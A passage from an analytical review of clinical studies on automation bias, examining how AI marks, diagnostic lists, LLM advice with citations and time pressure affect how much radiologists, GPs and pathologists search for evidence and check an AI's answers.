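Going to the AI's mark and studying it closely is a good way to search if the cancer lies under the mark, but it draws attention away from a cancer that lies elsewhere. With an accurate AI, an average over 150 women will mostly reflect marks in the right place, while Taib and colleagues singled out the cancers that had been missed, so both studies can be right. Radiologists who leave part of a breast unexamined because the AI hasn't marked it are depending on the AI, even if they find more cancers overall.

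Gommers made a similar point in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the society that publishes the study's journal, warning that relying too much on wrong suggestions could lead to missed cancers. The release describes the risk of wrong suggestions as relatively low because AI can read mammograms about as well as radiologists. But a low error rate doesn't make radiologists more likely to catch a cancer when the AI is wrong.

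AI marks don't always narrow the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around possible nodules, which are small round spots that may be cancer. The researchers placed the boxes to imitate an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. On the 96 X-rays where a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner when they could see the box. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole X-ray and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs.

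The order of the sessions could explain why this result looks like the opposite of the mammography result. The radiologists read the chest X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, while Taib and colleagues had their readers start without AI. Readers in both studies looked less in the second session, which familiarity with the task could cause by itself. Familiarity could easily explain much of the extra looking at the chest X-rays with boxes, but it doesn't easily explain why Taib and colleagues saw a change only when the AI was wrong.

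The study's figures for individual radiologists are a further reason not to equate quick looking with dependence. Twelve X-rays contained a nodule but had no box, even in the session with boxes. One radiologist, with five years' experience, judged 8 of these correctly in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them, where an unmarked X-ray might suggest healthy lungs. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes. The first radiologist was also by far the quickest on the correctly marked X-rays, with a median of about 5 seconds against 13 to 15 for the others, but was just as quick on them in the session without boxes. If the same was true of the unmarked X-rays, the boxes didn't cause the quick look, but they may have changed what the radiologist concluded from it. Three people and twelve X-rays are far too few to establish this, but eye-tracking studies need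 to be able to tell whether a tool makes clinicians look less or changes what they conclude from the same look.

### Reading time when the AI marks nothing

Radiologists who treat an unmarked image as safe should read it faster. In the study by Taib and colleagues, according to AuntMinnie, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI displayed no marks and 34 seconds when it displayed four or more. But these were different mammograms, and one with four suspicious-looking regions would probably take longer to read without AI as well. A better test would time readings of the same mammograms with and without the AI, and check whether reading time fell more for those the AI left unmarked than for those it marked.

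Gommers thinks something like this happened in her study. In the RSNA press release, she says low AI scores "likely reassured radiologists" and helped them move faster through clearly normal mammograms, while high scores prompted a second look. If radiologists read some mammograms faster and others more slowly, that would also fit with the average reading time, which hardly changed.

A screening service with a long queue would want this faster reading, but skipping checks is sensible only if low scores are very rarely wrong.

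### Questions in a consultation

The doctor in the invented case went wrong by not asking about recent operations. The experiments closest to his situation are on early diagnostic suggestions, which are lists of possible diagnoses that GPs see at the start of a consultation.

In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 GPs diagnose nine simulated patients online. They randomly assigned the GPs to see no list of suggested diagnoses, a list at the start, or a list after giving a first diagnosis. The GPs could ask any question, and a researcher on the phone chose the answer that appeared on their screen. One patient had a pulmonary embolism that a GP could mistake for a chest infection, as in the invented case.

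GPs with no list were right 63% of the time, and those with an early list 69%. The researchers found no difference in how many questions the groups asked or how long they took.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) then tested the idea with actors playing the patients. Thirty-four GPs saw six patients using their usual record software and, on another day, six different patients using a version that listed possible diagnoses. Again, the GPs were more accurate with the list, and they didn't order fewer tests.

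A trial in Japan tested a different kind of aid, an AI system that asks a patient about 20 questions before the doctor arrives, then produces a printout of the answers and the ten most relevant diseases. In *Evaluation of a Medical Interview-Assistance System Using Artificial Intelligence for Resident Physicians*, Kanazawa, Fujibayashi and colleagues (2023) had 20 first-year doctors interview actors with and without the printout. The doctors asked almost as many questions with the printout as without it, even though it gave them the answers to the questions the system had already asked.

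| Experiment | Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, with actors | Tests ordered per patient | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, with actors | Length of consultation | 13.7 minutes | 14.4 minutes |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues, with actors | Correct diagnoses | 49.5% | 58.3% |
| Kanazawa and colleagues | Questions asked per patient | 41 | 40 |
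| Kanazawa and colleagues | Length of interview | 390 seconds | 370 seconds |
| Kanazawa and colleagues | Correct disease among the three named | 39% | 56% |

Apart from the gains in accuracy, the 20 seconds the Japanese doctors saved is the only difference in the table that chance would not easily explain.

*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) describes a later analysis of the GPs' notes from the consultations with actors. Without the list, GPs mostly wrote down findings related to their final diagnosis. With it, they also recorded findings that bore on other possibilities. The software encouraged this by displaying the symptoms of any diagnosis the GP clicked on, to be ticked as present or absent. GPs may have ticked boxes for symptoms they would have asked about anyway. Still, the notes suggest that the list led GPs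 to gather information on a wider range of diagnoses without asking more questions.

These aids gave doctors more to think about, which limits what we can learn about dependence from the trials. In the online trial, the list held 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and always included the right one. GPs still had to work out which was correct, whereas a chatbot that puts pneumonia first and explains why seems to leave them much less to do. The trials are good evidence that a tool can help doctors without making them search less, but they didn't test what happens when a tool confidently gives a single wrong answer.

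### Confidence in the first diagnosis

Kourtidis and colleagues wanted to know why early lists had improved accuracy. They expected a list to make GPs less sure of their first idea and so lead them to look for more information before settling on it. In one of their three online experiments, 248 GPs and trainees each read about two patients. For each patient, they gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty in it from 0 to 10. They could then request up to seven more pieces of information, such as the family history. Before making requests about the second patient, they saw a list of 12 suggested diagnoses.

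The GPs requested an average of 4.37 pieces of information with the list and 4.16 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an earlier experiment with longer lists, GPs ordered almost exactly the same number of tests with or without a list.

The GPs' certainty was a much better predictor of how much they would search. Each extra point on the certainty scale was associated with about 8% fewer requests. If that relationship holds across the whole scale, a GP who starts at 8 would make about 29% fewer requests than one who starts at 4 (0.918^4 ≈ 0.71).

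The experiment doesn't show that an AI tool reduces searching by making doctors more confident. The GPs rated their certainty before they saw any suggestions, so the list can't have produced those ratings. The researchers also didn't manipulate the GPs' confidence. Some GPs may have felt certain because they recognized an easy case, and needed less information for the same reason.

In the trial with actors, GPs' average certainty in the final diagnosis was 8.0 out of 10 with the software and 7.6 without it. The rise was small but statistically reliable, yet GPs didn't order fewer tests or finish sooner. If each extra point of certainty reduced searching by 8% here too, a rise of 0.4 points would reduce it by only about 3%, which a trial with 34 GPs could hardly detect. A chatbot might raise doctors' confidence by much more, but researchers would need to measure this.

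In their last experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues tested whether GPs found it reassuring to see their own diagnosis on the list. They recruited new GPs, removed the most likely diagnosis from the list, and looked only at GPs whose first diagnosis had been the one removed. These GPs requested 4.42 pieces of information on average, compared with 4.38 among GPs in the previous experiment whose diagnosis had stayed on the list. But 18.9% of the GPs whose diagnosis was removed changed it, twice the 9.4% among those who saw theirs listed. Seeing their own diagnosis on the list may have made GPs less likely to change it, although it had almost no effect on how much information they requested.

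The design made it hard to detect a fall in searching. The GPs chose from a menu of information, and a menu that listed recent operations would have reminded the invented doctor to ask about them. The researchers also deliberately made the extra information uninformative, so a GP who requested everything learned little more than one who stopped early. Kourtidis and colleagues add that participants may not have been very engaged. Participants received a £10 voucher for one or two short cases, whereas GPs in the earlier online trial were paid for three hours' work and asked an average of 19 questions per patient.

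### Checking what the software has already checked

The evidence that people consult fewer sources is stronger for prescribing than for diagnosis. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) compared simulated prescribing with and without software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. The participants were medical students, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the same title. They could check whether a prescription was safe by looking up the drugs in outside references.

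Lyell and colleagues found that the students spent less of their time viewing this information when they had the software. They checked less even when the software was wrong, and in those cases less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

This comes close to the test for dependence, because the comparison without the software shows how much the students would otherwise have checked. The link between checking and errors is weaker evidence, since careful students may both check more and make fewer mistakes for other reasons. Students may also rely on an alert more than an experienced prescriber would, and checking a drug's safety is a narrower task than diagnosing a patient.

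The difference between this task and the GP trials may explain the different results. The students' references and the software both addressed whether the prescription was safe, so once the software appeared to have answered that, the students had little reason to look it up. The GPs' lists gave them new possibilities to rule out, and so new reasons to ask questions. On this interpretation, a tool is more likely to reduce searching when its output looks like the answer than when it looks like a set of things to consider. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of output directly.

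Research outside medicine suggests that people can be alert to one kind of failure and careless about another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced the system missing a fault, while the others only learned that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors. But they were as complacent as the others about the system's diagnoses, and followed wrong ones just as often. A radiologist who has learned to search carefully through images the AI hasn't marked may therefore still accept a chatbot's diagnosis without checking it.

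### Chatbots and the questions doctors don't ask

None of these consultation experiments used an LLM, so they don't show whether doctors who use a chatbot ask their patients fewer questions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the studies it identified had not directly tested whether fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely. Even such a test wouldn't necessarily show whether doctors ask fewer questions.

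The existing experiments suggest that a chatbot's effect depends on how the doctor uses it. A GP who asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses before the patient comes in is using it much like the early lists, which improved accuracy without measurably reducing how much information doctors gathered. The doctor in the invented case used it later, after gathering a few findings, and received what looked like an answer.

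In the online trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues, one group of GPs got help after giving a first diagnosis. They saw a list of the diagnoses they could not yet rule out, based on the questions they had asked, and could go back and ask more. A GP who had skipped the relevant questions about the patient with the embolism could have seen it on the list and gone back to ask them. Yet this group was right only 65% of the time, compared with 63% for GPs who had no list. The trial can't exclude a modest benefit, but the same kind of help seems less effective once a doctor already has an answer.

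## Less critical evaluation of the tool's answer

Even if the doctor in the invented case had asked every question and learned about the knee operation and the swollen calf, he could still have missed the clot by not checking the chatbot's answer against those facts.

Less critical evaluation is harder to observe than a shortened search, which researchers can detect from the questions clinicians don't ask and the records they don't open. Researchers mostly infer less critical evaluation from how many clinicians follow deliberately wrong advice.

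### How a wrong answer survives the evidence

To test a diagnosis, a doctor has to compare it with a rival. Suppose that, judging by the cough, fever and X-ray shadow alone, pneumonia is nine times as likely as a clot. Suppose also that 30% of patients with a clot have a swollen calf, compared with 3% of patients with pneumonia. These numbers are invented, but they show how much one finding can matter:

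odds of a clot against pneumonia = (1/9) × (0.30/0.03) = 10/9

The calf makes the clot slightly more likely than pneumonia, even though three other findings still fit pneumonia perfectly well.

A doctor who starts from the chatbot's answer may never make this comparison. He checks whether the findings fit pneumonia and feels surer with each one that does, although they also fit a clot. This is confirmation bias, which AHRQ describes as favoring information that agrees with what one already believes. Anchoring keeps him favoring pneumonia even when he notices the calf. AHRQ also warns about functional fixedness, or difficulty thinking beyond the most obvious solution, which could keep him from considering a clot at all.

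In the *Nature Medicine* study of skin disease, clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, according to Columbia DBMI, and LLM explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect. This is the best sign that anchoring is involved, because the order shouldn't matter if clinicians treated the advice as one more piece of evidence. But clinicians who see an answer first may also put less effort into the case, which would also make them defer more, even without anchoring.

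The evidence for confirmation bias is more ambiguous. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes earlier experiments in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. The paper presents this as a sign that suggestions make physicians favor confirming information. But physicians who were generally inclined to agree with suggestions would show the same pattern, even if they had weighed the findings carefully.

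### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

A clinician can also mistake a fluent argument for a sound one. Citations should help, because the clinician can check the argument against its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors use citations this way. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then decided whether to change their own.

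CORA helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. The results were more worrying in the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did.

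The passages were on the screen, with the relevant sentences highlighted. As Chanda and colleagues point out, no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. So in those 23 cases, the doctors misjudged the evidence in front of them. A doctor can make this mistake by accepting a passage that is about the right disease and the right drug but doesn't establish the point in question.

Chanda and colleagues think the citations made wrong answers look well founded, but the experiment can't show that the citations caused doctors to switch answers. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have already been persuaded and read support into a neutral passage. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, making doctors more likely both to rate the passages favorably and to switch. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the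 citations at random.

Other kinds of explanation haven't reliably solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from systematically biased AI advice in the vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-generated explanations made clinicians more likely to agree with the model despite its errors.

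### A trial with doctors trained in AI

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with doctors who might be expected to catch LLMs' mistakes because they knew how LLMs go wrong. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, came out as a preprint in 2025 and later in *NEJM AI*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

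Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from GPT-4o, the LLM behind ChatGPT at the time. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify* (2025), describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

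Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Under the scoring system in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for the top diagnosis, and for the next steps in investigating the patient. So a doctor could lose points for ignoring contrary evidence as well as for reaching the wrong conclusion.

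| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the raw gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points because they come from a statistical model. The top-diagnosis figures are average scores, with half credit for a reasonable but imperfect answer. However, their standard deviations are almost exactly what all-or-nothing scoring would produce, so the averages are very close to the share of cases the doctors got right.

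These averages understate the effect because they include three cases with no planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the difference in the other three must have been twice the average. Doctors offered the flawed advice would have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases (90.5 − 2 × 14.4), compared with about 90% among doctors who saw unaltered advice. Since some doctors never consulted ChatGPT, the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

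### Automation bias or wrong information

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the result may not be automation bias, because wrong information from a colleague also harms a doctor's reasoning. The participants might have done just as badly if a senior doctor had written the flawed recommendations. The trial shows that doctors gave worse answers with wrong advice than with good advice, but it can't show that they deferred to the advice because it came from a machine.

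If doctors defer to any confident advice, teaching them the particular weaknesses of LLMs will address only part of the problem. But a doctor who stops questioning a chatbot's answer still depends on it, even if a colleague's advice would have had the same effect.

A more basic limitation is that no group worked without AI, so the difference between the groups could reflect harm from bad advice, the loss of help from good advice, or both. Even if the doctors had ignored every flawed recommendation, the trial could have produced the same gap if their unaided reasoning score on those cases was about 62% (84.9 − 2 × 11.6). If they would have scored higher than that alone, the wrong advice made them worse.

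*Augmentation or erosion?* reports a different trial in which doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. If doctors would also have scored 74% unaided on Qazi's flawed cases, about half of the 23-point gap on those cases would be harm from the flawed answers, and the rest would be the loss of help that correct answers would have given. This is only an illustration, because the two trials used different doctors and cases. The review classifies findings from trials that lack a necessary comparison as "signals", which suggest hypotheses for further testing.

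Four comparisons on the same cases would separate the main explanations:

| Groups to compare | What the difference would show |
|---|---|
| Wrong AI advice and no advice | How much harm the wrong advice does |
| Correct AI advice and no advice | How much help doctors lose when the advice is wrong |
| Wrong advice labeled as AI and the same advice labeled as a colleague's | Whether doctors defer to AI in particular |
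| Wrong advice shown before and after the doctor's own diagnosis | How much seeing it first matters |

Researchers should also ask the doctors in every group to list the evidence against their preferred diagnosis, as Qazi and colleagues did. If doctors with AI listed less of it than unaided doctors, that would show they were questioning the answer less.

Wrong advice seems to have done much less damage in a trial that did include work without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses of lung samples with and without help from an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the researchers counted 12 of those (10%) as cases in which a pathologist was harmed by adopting its wrong answer. These were the model's own errors, whereas Qazi and colleagues planted theirs, and specialists may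 find a model's natural mistakes easier to recognize. The strict definition of harm may also leave out readings the pathologist would have got wrong anyway.

### The same advice under two labels

*Do as AI say*, the 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues mentioned earlier, compared advice labeled as coming from AI with advice labeled as coming from a human. Human experts wrote all of the advice. The 265 participants, who were radiologists or doctors in internal and emergency medicine, each diagnosed eight X-rays, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice.

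Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but the label had no detectable effect on their diagnostic accuracy. This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection, but it may not apply to current chatbots, because doctors in 2021 had far less experience with capable AI and the advice they read didn't include a chatbot's long, fluent reasoning.

Radiologists were right about 50% of the time when the advice was inaccurate, and the other doctors about 38%. Both groups scored roughly 40 percentage points higher when it was accurate. The experiment had no group without advice, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from inaccurate advice doing harm rather than accurate advice helping.

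Gaube and colleagues suggest that the doctors anchored on the advice and then looked for features that fitted it. They note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, but a decision-support system can answer before they have looked at it. Inaccurate advice made an especially large difference on two X-rays with abnormalities in places that doctors often overlook, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A doctor who already expects a normal X-ray has little reason to look at those places again.

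Chance could explain most of the repeated errors that made some doctors in the experiment seem especially easy to mislead. Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis on both X-rays with inaccurate advice. Radiologists were wrong on about half of these X-rays, so if every radiologist had the same chance of error on each X-ray, about 25% would have been wrong on both (0.496² ≈ 0.25). For the other doctors, the same calculation gives 39% (0.622² ≈ 0.39).

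Two X-rays per doctor are too few to distinguish doctors who tend to follow wrong advice from those who did so by chance. This helps explain why none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured, including years of experience, predicted who would follow wrong advice.

### What training about AI has shown

Every doctor in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the AI course, so the trial shows that trained doctors can still be misled. Training may still help, since untrained doctors might have done even worse. The same group has since tested a behavioral nudge on 72 AI-trained doctors, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

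Francesco Branda, who co-wrote a letter to *NEJM AI* about the results, told the Italian news agency LaPresse that training can sometimes leave doctors more exposed, because it makes them feel competent and therefore less vigilant. This could happen, but the trial had no untrained group, so it offers no evidence for it.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a study of second-year medical students, has the same gap. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, used an AI chatbot, and then ranked them again. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and 94 didn't change. Those who had done worst before using the chatbot improved most, though they also had the most room to improve.

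The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence, and consider this consistent with automation bias.

The influence ratings are weak evidence for this. A student who changed a ranking because of the chatbot should rate it as influential whether the change was good or bad. The ratings show that students noticed the influence, but not whether they could tell good advice from bad. To test that, the researchers would have had to ask students how likely each piece of advice was to be right. The 26 students who got worse are more worrying, but some of them might have changed their minds only because they had a second attempt.

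### Whether experience protects

Ciccozzi, Branda's co-author, told LaPresse that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable to the wrong advice than their younger colleagues. The preprint's abstract does not report this difference, and the trial's registration does not list it among the planned outcomes. If true, it would be alarming, because hospitals often count on senior doctors to catch mistakes.

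Comparing more and less experienced doctors within this trial would give weak evidence in any case. The margin of error on the overall difference in reasoning scores was about 5.7 points. If half the doctors in each group had more than ten years' experience, the margin for comparing the effect in the two halves would be twice as wide. The experienced doctors would then have had to lose about 11 points more than the others to rule out chance, and an uneven split would raise that threshold.

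Some experiments point the other way. In 2023, researchers in Cologne asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

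The protection looks much stronger in a recent study of trainees. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For every case, some residents saw an estimate that agreed with the experts and others saw a deliberately wrong one. The residents then chose the next step, such as ordering a biopsy or waiting for the next annual screening.

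| Residents | Right decisions with a correct estimate | Right decisions with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First to third year | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Fourth and fifth year | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For reports that described cancer, the early-stage residents' correct decisions fell from 92% to 48%. The senior residents had all completed a breast imaging rotation, and they seem to have recognized the mistakes. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage residents. The mistakes were probably easier to recognize than they would be in practice, because the wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents also worked from written descriptions of the images, so nobody had to spot a faint abnormality. With ten residents in each group, it is very uncertain how much seniority protected them.

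Junior doctors also have more to gain from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which AI helped the most junior readers most, alongside the Cologne experiment, in which they were more susceptible to wrong suggestions. In the paper's own study, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. The paper concludes that experience is not a "sufficient safeguard", but the specialists' gain from good AI support is weak evidence of how well they would resist bad advice.

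As in the experiments on skin lesions, familiarity with the task probably matters more than years in practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently, and a specialist can verify more than a generalist.

Experience protects clinicians only partly, and mostly when it helps them recognize the particular mistake. The senior residents could see that a low risk estimate didn't fit a report describing cancer. But a senior radiologist who would have missed a tumor behind the heart without the AI has much less basis for doubting an AI's normal reading of the X-ray.

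## Whether stress, time pressure and workload make it worse

Many people assume that clinicians depend on AI most when they are under stress. AHRQ states that people over-rely on automation particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload. It is easy to imagine that the doctor in the invented case would have asked about operations and looked at the woman's legs on a quiet morning, but skipped both with twelve people in the waiting room.

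The claim combines at least four conditions: acute stress, a time limit, a heavy workload and fatigue. They often occur together in a hospital, but each could affect reliance differently, and any of them could reduce it.

### How each condition could raise or lower reliance

Acute stress is the body's short-lived response to a threat, such as a patient collapsing. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, cite evidence that stress impairs the prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain needed for deliberate reasoning, and so shifts people toward quick, intuitive judgments. A stressed doctor might quickly accept an AI's answer, but might instead fall back on a familiar routine, which for most doctors treating a collapsing patient doesn't include a chatbot.

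A time limit raises c, the burden of checking in the checking threshold, because a minute spent on one question is no longer available for another. But consulting a tool also takes time, and a doctor with two minutes to decide may not be able to type in the findings and read the reply. A time limit therefore seems most likely to increase reliance on a tool whose answer is already on the screen, such as a mark on a scan.

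A heavy workload means too many cases, even if no single case has a deadline. A doctor who sees 16 patients in a four-hour clinic has 15 minutes for each, and one who sees 24 has ten. A three-minute check takes up 20% of the first doctor's time with a patient and 30% of the second's. But a busy doctor who has no fixed limit for each case can hurry through the easy patients and save time for the difficult ones. A busy doctor may also dismiss a tool's warnings unread, which reduces reliance on the tool but is not safer. AHRQ notes that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten the workload, but reviewing its output carefully uses up some of the time it saved.

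When people are tired, checking feels like more effort and is less likely to find an error. But people who know they are tired may check more carefully to compensate, and some laboratory studies of automation have found that people kept awake overnight do this.

### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

The most direct evidence from clinicians is about time limits. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumor cells. Pathologists do this routinely because genetic tests on a tumor need enough tumor DNA to work. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

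In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, in the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each session, a timer counted down from ten seconds. The image and the AI's output blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed, but participants could still submit a late answer. The researchers first planned a limit of about seven seconds, but testers found it too short, so the researchers set it to the fastest tester's average time per image.

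The AI was a working system, so its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because most of the images came from collections it had not been trained on.

The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumor cells as the true figure, because one kind of DNA sequencing requires that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been right alone saw a wrong estimate from the AI and ended up wrong. In another 29, participants corrected a wrong estimate after seeing correct advice from the AI.

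| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Right estimates reversed after wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those reversed estimates, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Reliance score, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The time limit made no difference to how often wrong advice reversed a right estimate, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. If we treat every estimate as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so a rise from 7% to 11% could have gone undetected.

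*Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that time pressure appeared to make these reversals more severe, because the reversed estimates were further from the truth under the time limit. Chance could easily explain the 8.4-point gap, because there were 19 estimates in each condition and they varied so much that the margin of error is about 12 points.

### Whether the pathologists relied more on the AI

The clearest sign that the time limit increased reliance is the rise in the reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant. The score resembles the weight of advice in the dermatology experiment by Küper and colleagues, but it ignores the direction in which someone moves:

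reliance score = |second − first| / (|second − first| + |second − AI|)

A pathologist who first estimated 40%, saw an AI estimate of 80% and then answered 30% would have moved away from the AI but would still score 10/(10 + 50) = 0.17. Any random variation between the two sessions therefore counts as some reliance. People with only ten seconds probably give more variable answers, which could raise the score even if they give the AI no more attention.

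Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that does take direction into account. It predicts the final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. Without the time limit, the first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had 0.41. With the limit, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. This is better evidence that pathologists relied more on the AI when hurried, though the paper doesn't report testing whether the change in weights was larger than chance would produce. Participants' unaided estimates were also less accurate under the limit, which could also explain the change. A hurried first estimate was a poorer record of what the pathologist thought of the image, so it would predict the final estimate less well and get a lower weight even if the pathologist relied on the AI no more than before.

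More experienced participants relied on the AI less. The score fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of years in practice. The paper doesn't examine whether the time limit affected experienced participants less.

If the pathologists did rely more on the AI under the time limit, that may have helped them. The limit raised their average error by 1.7 points without AI and by 0.5 points with it. That difference could be due to chance, but pathologists using AI under the limit were on average slightly more accurate than pathologists with neither AI nor a limit (an average error of 12.2 points against 13.6).

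### What the 7% measures

The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The share of people's right answers that wrong advice overturned is therefore much higher. The 14% that Küper and colleagues found for dermatologists is a share of right answers, and the same reversals would be only about 1.5% of all the dermatologists' ratings. If the pathology AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, and every participant had started out right on those five, there would have been 140 opportunities for a reversal, and the 38 reversals would be 27% of them. The pathology paper doesn't report the actual number of opportunities.

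Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without AI. A pathologist who estimates 23% one day could easily estimate 27% for the same image two weeks later, which would cross the threshold. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this task as one on which pathologists often disagree with each other. Nobody in the experiment made both estimates without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many reversals came from ordinary inconsistency.

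Three papers draw on this experiment, so their results are not independent. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 38 reversals, and the 2026 paper extends that analysis. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* uses the same 28 participants to study confirmation bias and reports that time pressure weakened this bias.

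That last result sounds like good news about time pressure, but it may be the increase in reliance in another form. The researchers looked at estimates that were wrong in the same direction as both the participant's first estimate and the AI's. They measured how strongly the gap between the final estimate and the AI's grew with the gap between the first estimate and the AI's. If someone gives the AI's estimate a weight of w and their own a weight of 1 − w, then:

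final gap = (1 − w) × first gap

The researchers' measure of this link fell from 0.65 without the time limit to 0.56 with it. In this simple model, that equals a rise in the weight given to the AI from 0.35 to 0.44, whether or not the AI agreed with the participant. The researchers recognized that people who give AI a fixed weight would produce such a link without any confirmation bias, so they also compared advice close to the first estimate with advice far from it. They didn't repeat that comparison with and without the time limit.

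### Where "over 30% of participants" comes from

Heudel, Crochet and Filori give a much larger figure in their 2026 review of deskilling. They write that in web-based experiments in computational pathology, over 30% of participants reversed correct initial diagnoses after incorrect AI suggestions under time constraints. The description matches the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, but that figure appears in neither the first report of the experiment nor the 2026 paper on it. Both report 7%, which is a share of decisions rather than participants.

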